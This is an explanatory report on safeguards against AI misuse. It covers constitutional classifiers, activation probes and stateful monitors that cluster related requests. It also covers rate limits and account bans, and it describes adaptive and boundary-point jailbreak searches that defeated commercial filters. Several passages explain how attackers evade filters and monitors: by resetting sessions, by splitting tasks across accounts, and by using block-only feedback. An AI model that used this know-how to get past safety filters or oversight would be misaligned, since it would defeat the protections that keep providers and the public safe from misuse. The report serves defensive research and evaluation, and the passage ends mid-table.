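A stateless classifier is a filter that scores each request or conversation without considering the same user's earlier ones. AI companies rely on these classifiers because the filters can stop a harmful answer while the model is still writing it. The best ones now add about 1% to the cost of running a model. They have performed well against human testers but much worse against programs that can make repeated attempts.

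### Building a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method that Anthropic has since built on. The method starts with a written policy, or constitution, that lists forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. Without the permitted list, the classifier would block many more harmless questions.

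Next, a language model with no safety training writes requests that cover the whole policy, with harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and applies known jailbreak techniques, and a model invents further attacks. Each example keeps its label through these changes, which pushes the classifier to learn what a request means instead of how it looks. The developers also add harmless text from contractors.

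They then train two classifiers on this data. An input classifier reads the request. An output classifier scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), and the service cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. In training, the output classifier has to predict from each partial answer whether the whole answer will be harmful. The main part of its training penalty is

loss = sum over t of BCE(y, p_t)

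Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and p_t is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that grows as p_t moves away from y.

Finally, the developers choose the threshold. Suppose a classifier gives a student's question about the history of nerve agents a score of 0.4 and a disguised request for a recipe a score of 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 separates them. If an attacker rewords the request until it scores 0.35, only a threshold below 0.35 will stop it, and that threshold would also block the student's question. To avoid this trade-off, the developers need to train a classifier that scores the two requests further apart.

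Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and at first diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In August it rewrote the policy to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Anthropic's hacking classifier within days of the launch, and Anthropic quickly retrained it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new version blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Across all topics, Anthropic said, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. That is far more often than for the systems described below, because Anthropic set the safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless.

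### Screening cheaply first

The first Constitutional Classifiers worked, but they took a lot of compute to run. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to search for a universal jailbreak of a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on nearly all harmful questions in an area. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, though the prototype also refused too many harmless requests for everyday use.

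A more practical version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. This version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak for the system.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor. They found that attackers could get past separate input and output checks by making the answer meaningful only to someone who had read the question, so they built a classifier that reads the two together. This made attacks harder but increased the compute needed for filtering by half. They then added a first check that uses less compute and sent only suspicious exchanges to the classifier.

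In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies them by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are learned numbers, and σ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. On one open model, a probe of this kind needs about 20,000 times less arithmetic per token than a small separate classifier. The system averages the probe's scores over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't block an answer. If the average is high enough, a separate classifier scores the exchange, and a weighted mix of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier) determines the outcome.

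The table shows the design at each of its four stages. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it drew useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Filtering cost, relative to separate checks | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
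| One check on question and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The large saving in compute is easy to believe, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the last figure rests on a single weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate in the first row, the same number of attempts would reveal 3.7 weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The rewards and some of the questions also changed between tests. Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it published in 2025. The drop from the 0.073% in the table is about a third.

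Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for either two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some for the version without the probe, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Google uses similar probes to detect requests for help with hacking. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model, which decides. The cascade made slightly fewer errors than using the language model on every request, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

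Kramár and colleagues set the probe's own threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight w is 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. A false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack because nearly all traffic is harmless. The next table compares the chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, on some of the test sets.

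| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks that a language model had reworded | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe does well on very long prompts because it averages its scores over runs of ten tokens and uses the highest average. A simpler probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks, since a few harmful lines hardly change the average of a million tokens. The last row is more worrying because a language model had reworded each attack only once, without any feedback from the probe, and more than two in five still got past it. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little against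 attackers who adapt.

A cascade also depends heavily on its first check, because a request that passes there gets no further scrutiny. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji built a defence of this kind for small open models in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026). Its first classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. They dropped the classifier and protected every request instead. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the same risk by making the first check very sensitive. Their probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, roughly a hundred times as much as the system finally refuses.

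Newer probes can also monitor long sessions in which an AI agent uses tools. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained one on more than a million labelled passages. In a difficult test, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions. It flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. Running the probe on an extra graphics card slowed the service's text generation by 0.6%. The probe carries information forward only within a conversation, so an attacker can reset it by starting a new one.

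### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Evaluations based on human testers and recorded attacks leave out an attacker who studies a defence and builds a search to defeat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other groups, tested 12 published defences against such an attacker. One of the attacks it used was a prompt optimiser of the same family as GEPA.

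For most of the 12 defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero, and most of the new rates were above 90%. The four examples in the table all defend against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or email take control of a model that reads it.

| Defence | Method | Earlier result | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text and tells the model to treat it as data, not instructions | As low as 1% success | Over 95% success |
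| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% success | Over 95% success |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 2% success | 96% success |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Almost no attacks missed | Bypassed in every case |

The 1% figures come from a fixed set of attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran themselves, and the other earlier results come from the defences' developers. Four of the 12 defences were filters like those in this section. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Among the defences against jailbreaks, it succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a protective prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. More than 500 people also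 competed to break a selection of the defences, and together they beat every challenge.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so a lenient judge can't explain these results. But the attackers had plenty of computing power and could see a filter's confidence score when they attacked it, advantages that a real attacker might lack. The score shows whether a change has helped even if the filter still blocks the attack. At least three of the four filters were also small models, much weaker than the ones that guard Claude. The study confirms that fixed tests understate the risk, but it doesn't show how well the strongest commercial filters would do if they revealed only whether they blocked a request.

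### The attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters

In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated attack that needs only black-box access. The only feedback the attack uses is whether the filter blocked each request. It produced universal jailbreaks for two of the strongest filters in commercial use.

| Filter | Cost of the search | Requests | Average score | Best of 50 tries |
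|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | About $330 | 660,000 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | About $210 | 800,000 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how much of the expected technical detail appeared in answers to harmful biology questions that the search had not used. Against Anthropic's filter, the attack raised the average from 0% to 25.5%, and some basic extra prompting raised it to 68%. The search took about 90 times as many requests as the longest GEPA run described earlier. Each request cost at most about a twentieth of a cent, so money was hardly an obstacle.

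The prices alone are misleading, though, because they leave out the months of research behind the method. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. The institute also used accounts that were exempt from bans. The accompanying paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), points out that the search sets off many flags, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost access long before the end. The attack defeats only the classifier, so the team needed a separate, human-written jailbreak to overcome the model's own refusals.

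Anthropic and OpenAI saw the results before publication, and both have since added measures against this attack. In its announcement, the institute gave no test results for those measures and didn't say which generation of Anthropic's classifiers the attack had beaten. It has withheld the code and some details of the method. A few months later, the same team got hacking tips out of the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

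### Unlimited tries

These attacks work because every classifier makes some mistakes, however well it is trained, and a stateless one treats the attacker's thousandth attempt exactly like the first. A blocked request costs the attacker a fraction of a cent and shows that one version didn't work.

Suppose a filter wrongly passes one in 100,000 of the versions an attacker might write. A person who tries 50 a day would need more than five years to find one, on average. A program that sends 660,000 requests would find six or seven, even if it chose them at random. If the filter wrongly passed only one in a million, the program would need ten times as many requests to find the same number, which at the institute's prices would raise the bill from about $330 to $3,300.

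Real attackers often need far fewer attempts. The best defence that Bayoumi and colleagues tested on one small model let through 9.7% of a fixed set of attacks. When an attacking model could make ten attempts at each harmful request, it succeeded on 45.0%. Most of the increase came from the extra attempts. In a smaller test, an attacker that never saw the replies still succeeded on 41 of 100 requests.

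The same problem makes average results look better than they are. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on their model and found that the probe cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But at least one attack still worked for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, and an attacker needs only one. The attacks were also designed without feedback from the probe, so a search aimed at evading it would probably find more that succeed.

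A company could try to hide the filter's decisions so that an attacker learns less from each attempt. Anthropic did this with some safeguards, then reversed the decision. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the company's apology, in which Anthropic said that users should be able to see what safeguards are in place. The company added that visible safeguards are easier to work around, and that keeping them robust will mean more false positives. A company could instead let the attacker see each block but keep count of them, which requires a system that links requests together.

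### What these filters still stop

Few attackers have the institute's skills or its protected accounts. The institute notes that Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop less skilled people who have less time and can make fewer requests, and the evidence that the classifiers work against such people is much stronger. Thousands of hours of paid attempts produced very few universal jailbreaks. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models, though they eventually got past every system they tested.

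Filters should also help against the simplest trick in the hackers' logs, a false claim of permission. Anthropic says that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing and the writing of attack code for everyone, because it can't yet tell which users have permission. If the classifiers follow that policy, a claim to own the target system makes no difference. But security professionals also lose a tool for legitimate work.

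An attack that gets past the filter may produce a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that disguise both the question and the answer. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Someone without expert knowledge would struggle to spot the mistakes. The difference suggests that an attacker could find other jailbreaks that do less damage, and an optimiser could search for them by including answer quality in the score it maximises.

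Nasr and colleagues also regard filters as useful against unsophisticated attacks, despite their results. But a filter covers only the subjects in its written policy. The strongest classifiers cover weapons and hacking. Anthropic's hacking policy leaves out fraud and social engineering unless they involve malware or another form of hacking, although separate classifiers cover some of what it omits. Disinformation and most phishing are also harder to define in a policy because the text often looks harmless out of context.

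## Monitors that link related requests

An automated search sends a service thousands of requests, many of which differ only slightly from earlier ones. A stateless classifier checks each request separately, so it can't connect them. A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier requests, links those that seem related and assesses them together. The UK's AI Security Institute called for this kind of monitoring when it published its attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters. In tests, stateful monitors have stopped most off-the-shelf searches, but they can also block many more harmless requests than stateless classifiers do.

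### Near-copies of a picture

The idea of linking related requests comes from research on image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. An attacker with black-box access finds this change by trial and error, much as a prompt optimiser finds better wording. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) pointed out in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that these attacks send a long series of nearly identical pictures, and they built a monitor to look for them.

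The monitor kept a record of each user's recent pictures. A neural network turned every picture into a list of 256 numbers, producing similar lists for rotated, cropped or brightened copies. The monitor then measured the average distance between a new picture's list and the 50 most similar lists in the record, and raised an alarm if that distance fell below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would set off an alarm.

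Existing attacks still succeeded against this monitor, but they set off many alarms. One type took about 325,000 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms. Another took about 14,700 queries and set off 288. Both rates are about one alarm every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum for a monitor that needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison. If the service closed the account at each alarm, an attacker would need hundreds of accounts to fool the classifier once.

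Some attackers have hundreds of accounts, so *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each new picture with those from all users. It reduces a picture to a fingerprint of 50 codes, each calculated from a short run of pixels, and raises an alarm if more than 25 of them match an earlier fingerprint. Most types of attack set off the first alarm within seven queries. When Blacklight rejected every picture it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Later image monitors mostly keep the same general design and differ in how they measure similarity, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

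Blacklight's false-positive rate was below 0.1% on harmless pictures from standard research collections, which contain few near-copies. The rate would probably be higher with real users, because someone who uploads ten photos of the same dog looks more like an attacker.

### Why text is harder

Legitimate repetition is a bigger problem with language models. A class of students may paste in the same homework question, and a company may send the same instructions thousands of times a day with a different invoice attached. Ordinary prompt optimisation looks suspicious too, since the shop in the email-sorting example sent 400 requests that differed only in the email and a few lines of instructions. Because similarity alone isn't a sign of attack, a monitor for text also has to judge whether the similar requests are harmful.

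Similarity is also harder to measure, as Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. Nearly identical pictures have nearly identical pixels, but two requests can mean the same thing without sharing a word. Text monitors get around this with an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a long list of numbers) and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

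similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two vectors. The top of the fraction multiplies their matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a low value means the texts have little in common.

Sabolić and colleagues also write the difference between the two kinds of filter in symbols. A stateless classifier computes C(x_t), where x_t is the latest request and the result is 1 to block it or 0 to allow it. A stateful one computes

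C(x_t, S_{t−1})

where S_{t−1} is whatever the monitor has stored from earlier requests. After each decision it updates the store by a fixed rule U, so that S_t = U(S_{t−1}, x_t). The store starts empty. This means that the same request can get through on Monday and fail on Tuesday because of what other people sent in between. Stateful monitors differ mainly in what they put in S.

### Remembering one user's requests

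A simple way to link requests is to store each user's most suspicious ones. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a benchmark to test this. They wanted questions that a weak model gets wrong and that a strong model refuses but could answer. From 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity. To do well, an attacker has to get help from the strong model without asking directly, for example by splitting a question into parts that look innocent.

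The monitor stored up to 30 prompts per user, keeping those that a small safety classifier scored as most suspicious. It didn't simply keep the latest prompts because a busy account would soon fill the store with harmless requests. When the user sent a new prompt, a language model read the stored ones together and decided whether the user was trying to do harm.

The researchers measured the gain by AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Storing prompts raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small classifier and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger model. The test was demanding because the harmless prompts also covered sensitive subjects. However, the false-positive rate could rise sharply when harmful prompts made up a small share of a user's traffic. The monitor also depends on the service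 identifying which requests come from the same person.

### Grouping requests across accounts

Members of the same team later built a monitor that doesn't need this information. The monitor, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), stores groups of similar requests from all users and handles each new request in five steps.

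1. An ordinary monitor, which sees only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the request and the conversation so far into a vector.
3. The program compares this vector with the centre of every existing group. If the closest centre is similar enough, the request joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one.
4. If the request looks suspicious, or its group has collected enough suspicious material from different sessions, a second language model reads the group's most suspicious examples alongside the new request.
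5. The second model allows or refuses the request.

A group's centre is the average of its members' vectors. When a request with vector e joins a group of n members, the program can update the centre c without going back to the older requests:

new c = (n × c + e) / (n + 1)

The centres also keep the amount of computation in step 3 manageable. If a million earlier requests fall into 10,000 groups, each new request needs 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. Few requests go on to step 4, so the monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

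Sabolić and colleagues built a simpler version in which the second model checks a group as soon as it has five members, and a group it classifies as harmful stays blocked. The invented example below follows this version and uses their similarity threshold of 0.6. The stateless filter blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more.

| Account | Request | Filter score | Closest group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
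| A | Disguised harmful request, version 1 | 0.62 | None yet | Filter blocks it; starts group 1 |
| B | Question about tax | 0.02 | Group 1 (0.11) | Allowed; starts group 2 |
| C | Harmful request, version 2 | 0.58 | Group 1 (0.92) | Filter blocks it; joins group 1 |
| A | Harmful request, version 3 | 0.55 | Group 1 (0.90) | Filter blocks it; joins group 1 |
| D | Student's chemistry question | 0.20 | Group 1 (0.48) | Allowed; starts group 3 |
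| E | Harmful request, version 4 | 0.53 | Group 1 (0.91) | Filter blocks it; joins group 1 |
| C | Harmful request, version 5 | 0.47 | Group 1 (0.89) | Filter misses it; second model reads group 1 and blocks it |
| F | Harmful request, version 6 | 0.41 | Group 1 (0.88) | Filter misses it; group 1 is already blocked |

Version 5 would have got past the filter without the monitor. The monitor blocks versions 5 and 6 too, so the attacker can't tell that the wording had started to work. This probably hinders a search more than any single block does, because an optimiser needs feedback on which changes helped.

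The student got an answer because the chemistry question scored only 0.48 for similarity to group 1. If the threshold had been 0.4, the monitor would have added the question to that group, and later students with similar questions would have been blocked. A higher threshold wrongly blocks fewer students but links fewer of the attacker's requests.

### A test on divided cyberattacks

Brown and colleagues designed their monitor for hacking tasks that an attacker divides among many accounts, much as the operators of Hephaestus divided theirs among AI agents. The researchers built such an attack, in which a weak model planned the work and gave small pieces of it to GPT-5.2 agents, none of which saw the whole task. The weak model solved none of the hard test tasks alone, but it solved 37% to 40% of them with this help. An ordinary monitor caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as it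 caught earlier kinds.

The researchers then hid the attacks among recordings of harmless work by coding agents and web assistants. The table compares the cluster monitor with the best ordinary monitor at similar false-positive rates. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, so the gain should come from linking conversations rather than from a more capable model.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
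|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cluster | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cluster | 65.8% | 1.47% |

An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any harmful request in it. This rule is generous, because the attacker may already have most of what they wanted by the time of the refusal. But the cluster monitor also intervened about 30% earlier than the ordinary one.

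To estimate how often a flag would be right, suppose there are 1,000 attacks and 100,000 harmless conversations. The cluster monitor would catch 658 attacks and refuse something in 1,470 harmless conversations:

precision = 658 / (658 + 1,470) ≈ 31%

For the ordinary monitor, the same sum gives 27%.

Even 31% is too high, because the calculation mixes units. The 65.8% detection rate is measured per attack, and each attack is spread over several conversations. The 1.47% false-alarm rate and the ratio of a hundred harmless conversations to each harmful one are based on single conversations. If each attack took five conversations, a thousand harmful conversations would make up only 200 attacks. The monitor would catch about 132 of them and still raise 1,470 false alarms. If it raised one flag per attack, 8% of its flags would be right. The figure would be 31% only if the monitor flagged every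 conversation in every attack it caught.

On a real service, probably far fewer than one in 100 conversations are harmful, so an even smaller share of the monitor's flags would be correct. Brown and colleagues also found that the cluster monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. A flag from this monitor could justify refusing one request or asking a person to review it, but it seems much too weak to justify closing an account.

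Some of the false alarms may come from the test's policy, which was deliberately strict and could block legitimate security work. GPT-4.1 mini is also an old, small model, and a better model might make fewer mistakes.

Six people with full knowledge of how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to beat successive versions of it. Their attempts helped the researchers fix several faults. One was that ambiguous examples stayed in a group's record too long and caused false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and shows the second model only the most suspicious examples.

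In the exercise, the monitor also unexpectedly helped against ordinary jailbreaks. People looking for a jailbreak tended to reuse variants of the same attack in new sessions and under new user names. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material built up in other sessions, while extra material in the same conversation helped only up to a point. An automated search reuses its earlier attempts even more than a person does, so it should be easier for such a monitor to catch.

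### Stopping automated jailbreak searches

Sabolić and colleagues tested this directly with their version of the monitor, using newer OpenAI models. They ran two automated attacks on 35 harmful requests. The UK institute's boundary-point attack could use up to 250,000 queries per request. PAIR, an older method in which a language model rewrites the prompt after each attempt, could use up to 9,600. The only feedback either attack received was whether the defence had blocked each query.

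| Attack | Success against the stateless filter | Success with the cluster monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary-point attack | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% |

The drop is far too large to be due to chance, although with only 35 requests the true rate could be as high as about 8%, despite the observed 0%. The monitor blocked every group from the boundary-point attack within a few queries, long before the search could have gained much information.

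The test made the monitor's task easier because these runs contained no harmless traffic that could obscure the attack. The stateless filter was also a general-purpose model with safety instructions, weaker than the specially trained classifiers that protect Claude. Attackers who adapted their searches to the monitor evaded it in nearly every case.

The monitor's main drawback was that it blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35% for the stateless filter alone. These requests came from public collections of real chats, so the rates might differ for a company's own traffic.

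Part of the increase probably comes from blocking whole groups, since one wrong judgement then affects everyone who later asks something similar. The second model also checked every group that reached five members, even if it looked harmless. Brown and colleagues' version calls the second model only after finding suspicious material, which should give that model fewer chances to be wrong. Sabolić and colleagues suggest improving the second model's instructions, but they didn't test this.

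Another way to reduce false alarms is to train the embedding model for the task. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one to place requests that serve the same harmful goal close together, even when they look unrelated, and to keep harmless requests away from them. TwinGate blocks a request if its vector is close enough to that of any earlier request. It uses no account information.

TwinGate also uses a second embedding model, without the special training, to check whether a request almost exactly matches an earlier one. If it does, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision, so that harmless requests don't set off an alarm merely because there are many copies of them. But if TwinGate wrongly refuses a harmless request, the person who sent it will presumably get the same refusal on every retry.

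In tests on harmful tasks split across several requests, TwinGate blocked at least one request in more than 76% of cases, and it blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. That false-positive rate is much lower than the cluster monitors', but the tests aren't directly comparable. TwinGate's developers had used a safety classifier to remove suspicious requests from the harmless set, which excluded many of the borderline questions that cause false alarms in practice.

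TwinGate's result may also be hard to reproduce under stricter conditions. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten monitoring policies, including adaptations of TwinGate and the cluster monitor. None reliably stopped divided attacks while wrongly refusing at most 1% of comparable harmless requests. The researchers conclude that services need further evidence or controls, such as reliable links between accounts or a cost for opening new ones.

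### Reviewing traffic at scale

More false alarms are acceptable in a monitor that only alerts staff than in one that blocks requests, because staff can dismiss them before they affect users. Anthropic has described two systems of this kind.

The first, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*, looks for patterns across many users. A language model extracts a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and task. Clio turns these descriptions into vectors, groups similar ones, and uses a model to write a title and summary for each group. It then arranges the groups in a hierarchy so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category.

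A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, a company could review a million for less than $500.

Anthropic has used Clio to find misuse that no single conversation would have revealed. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. This resembles a shared jailbreak, although Tamkin and colleagues don't say how anyone found the prompt.

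As of 2024, Anthropic took no automatic action based on a Clio group alone, because a harmless user could end up in a suspicious group. Staff can also use the groups to find mistakes in other filters. Clio showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers were wrongly flagging people asking for help with their CVs or discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

The same method can block requests as they arrive. Sabolić and colleagues built a Clio-style monitor that did this, and it also reduced the success rate of the unmodified boundary-point attack to 0%.

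Clio's main weakness is that it misses rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. It could well detect a search that sends thousands of similar prompts, but it would probably miss someone who ran the search on another model and used the finished jailbreak once.

The second system looks at one user in depth. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic uses it to watch for misuse when Claude operates a computer. A click on a web page could be part of testing a website or part of a fraud that collects money for fake advertising clicks, and the difference shows only over many clicks.

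A language model first reduces each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a summary of a few hundred. A model can then read hundreds of summaries at once and write a report on what the user is doing. The report rates the likely harm and cites specific interactions as evidence. Staff read the reports with worrying ratings, then check the cited interactions and a random sample of others before deciding what to do.

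This works only if the first summaries are reliable. Anthropic's staff compared a sample of them with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the behaviour was harmful. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically mentioned. A classifier trained on a fixed list of harms might have missed them.

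Sumers and colleagues present the two systems as complementary. Per-user reports could reveal someone who rewords the same refused request hundreds of times from one account, while Clio is better suited to detecting the same pattern across many accounts. Either review may come after the model has given a harmful answer, but staff could still use it to interrupt a long search, or to find the prompt that worked and retrain the filter to block it.

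## Rate limits, account bans and logs

A company that hosts a model can limit how often each customer uses it, close accounts that repeatedly trigger filters, and keep logs for later investigation. These controls make repeated attempts harder, whatever the prompts contain. How well they work depends mainly on how many attempts an attack needs, which ranges from about ten to hundreds of thousands in published attacks.

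### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each try has the same probability p of getting past a filter, and no try affects another. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 5,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | Over 99.999% |
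| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |

A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts would almost certainly let at least one through if an attacker could make 5,000. Cutting the number of tries to a tenth helps as much as cutting the filter's failure rate to a tenth, and is usually much easier. For an attacker with 1,000 tries and a 0.1% chance of success on each, either change lowers the chance of getting through at least once from 63% to 9.5%.

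In practice, tries do affect one another. The exact formula is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the chance that the first try succeeds, p₂ is the chance that the second succeeds if the first has failed, and so on.

These chances rise if the attacker learns from each failure. If p starts at 0.1% and is multiplied by 1.1 after every failure, the chance of success within 50 tries is about 70%, compared with about 5% without learning. The UK's AI Security Institute saw an extreme case of this when it developed its attack on commercial filters. Random search failed completely even against basic classifiers, while a search that used each result to choose the next try beat much stronger classifiers.

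Failures can also be correlated, so that each failure lowers the chance that the next try succeeds. Suppose a model never answers nine out of ten harmful questions, however often someone asks, and answers the tenth 1% of the time. The average chance per try is 0.1%, so the simple formula gives 63% after 1,000 tries. The true figure is 10%, because extra tries only help with the one weak question. A tester therefore can't calculate a persistent attacker's success rate from the success rate for single tries.

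### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. The table applies two possible limits to searches from earlier sections.

| Search | Requests | At one a second | At 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-query jailbreak | 10 | 10 seconds | Less than a day |
| SIMBA, default settings | 3,300 | 55 minutes | 3.3 days |
| Longest GEPA run on Qwen3 8B | 7,100 | 2 hours | 7.1 days |
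| UK institute's attack | 660,000 | 7.6 days | 660 days |

A cap of 1,000 queries a day would have stretched the institute's search to almost two years, by which time the provider would probably have replaced the model or retrained the filter. The same cap would delay an ordinary optimiser by a few days, which is unlikely to deter many attackers, and it would do nothing against the jailbreak method by Tan and colleagues, which needs only ten queries per question.

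The same cap would be a serious problem for many honest customers. A company that reads 20,000 invoices a day would need 20 days to do one day's work. Providers therefore tend to allow more requests from customers who spend more or have a longer record. An attacker who steals one of those accounts gets its higher limit.

Attackers can also get around a per-account cap by opening more accounts. With 660 accounts each sending 1,000 requests a day, the institute's search would take one day. A provider could also count requests by payment card or network address, but criminals can use stolen cards, and everyone at a university may share a few network addresses.

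A cap on blocked requests would be better targeted, because most honest customers rarely set off a filter. An attacker whose prompts keep getting blocked would quickly use up the allowance, while the invoice company could carry on as before. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a cap on a commercial language model, so the case for it is theoretical.

### Warnings and bans

GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes how providers can respond when a filter keeps blocking a user's requests. A provider may mark the user as high-risk, then send a warning, temporarily reduce the user's access or close the account. Deciding how many flags are too many is difficult, as these invented accounts show.

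| Account | Requests a day | Share flagged | Flags a day |
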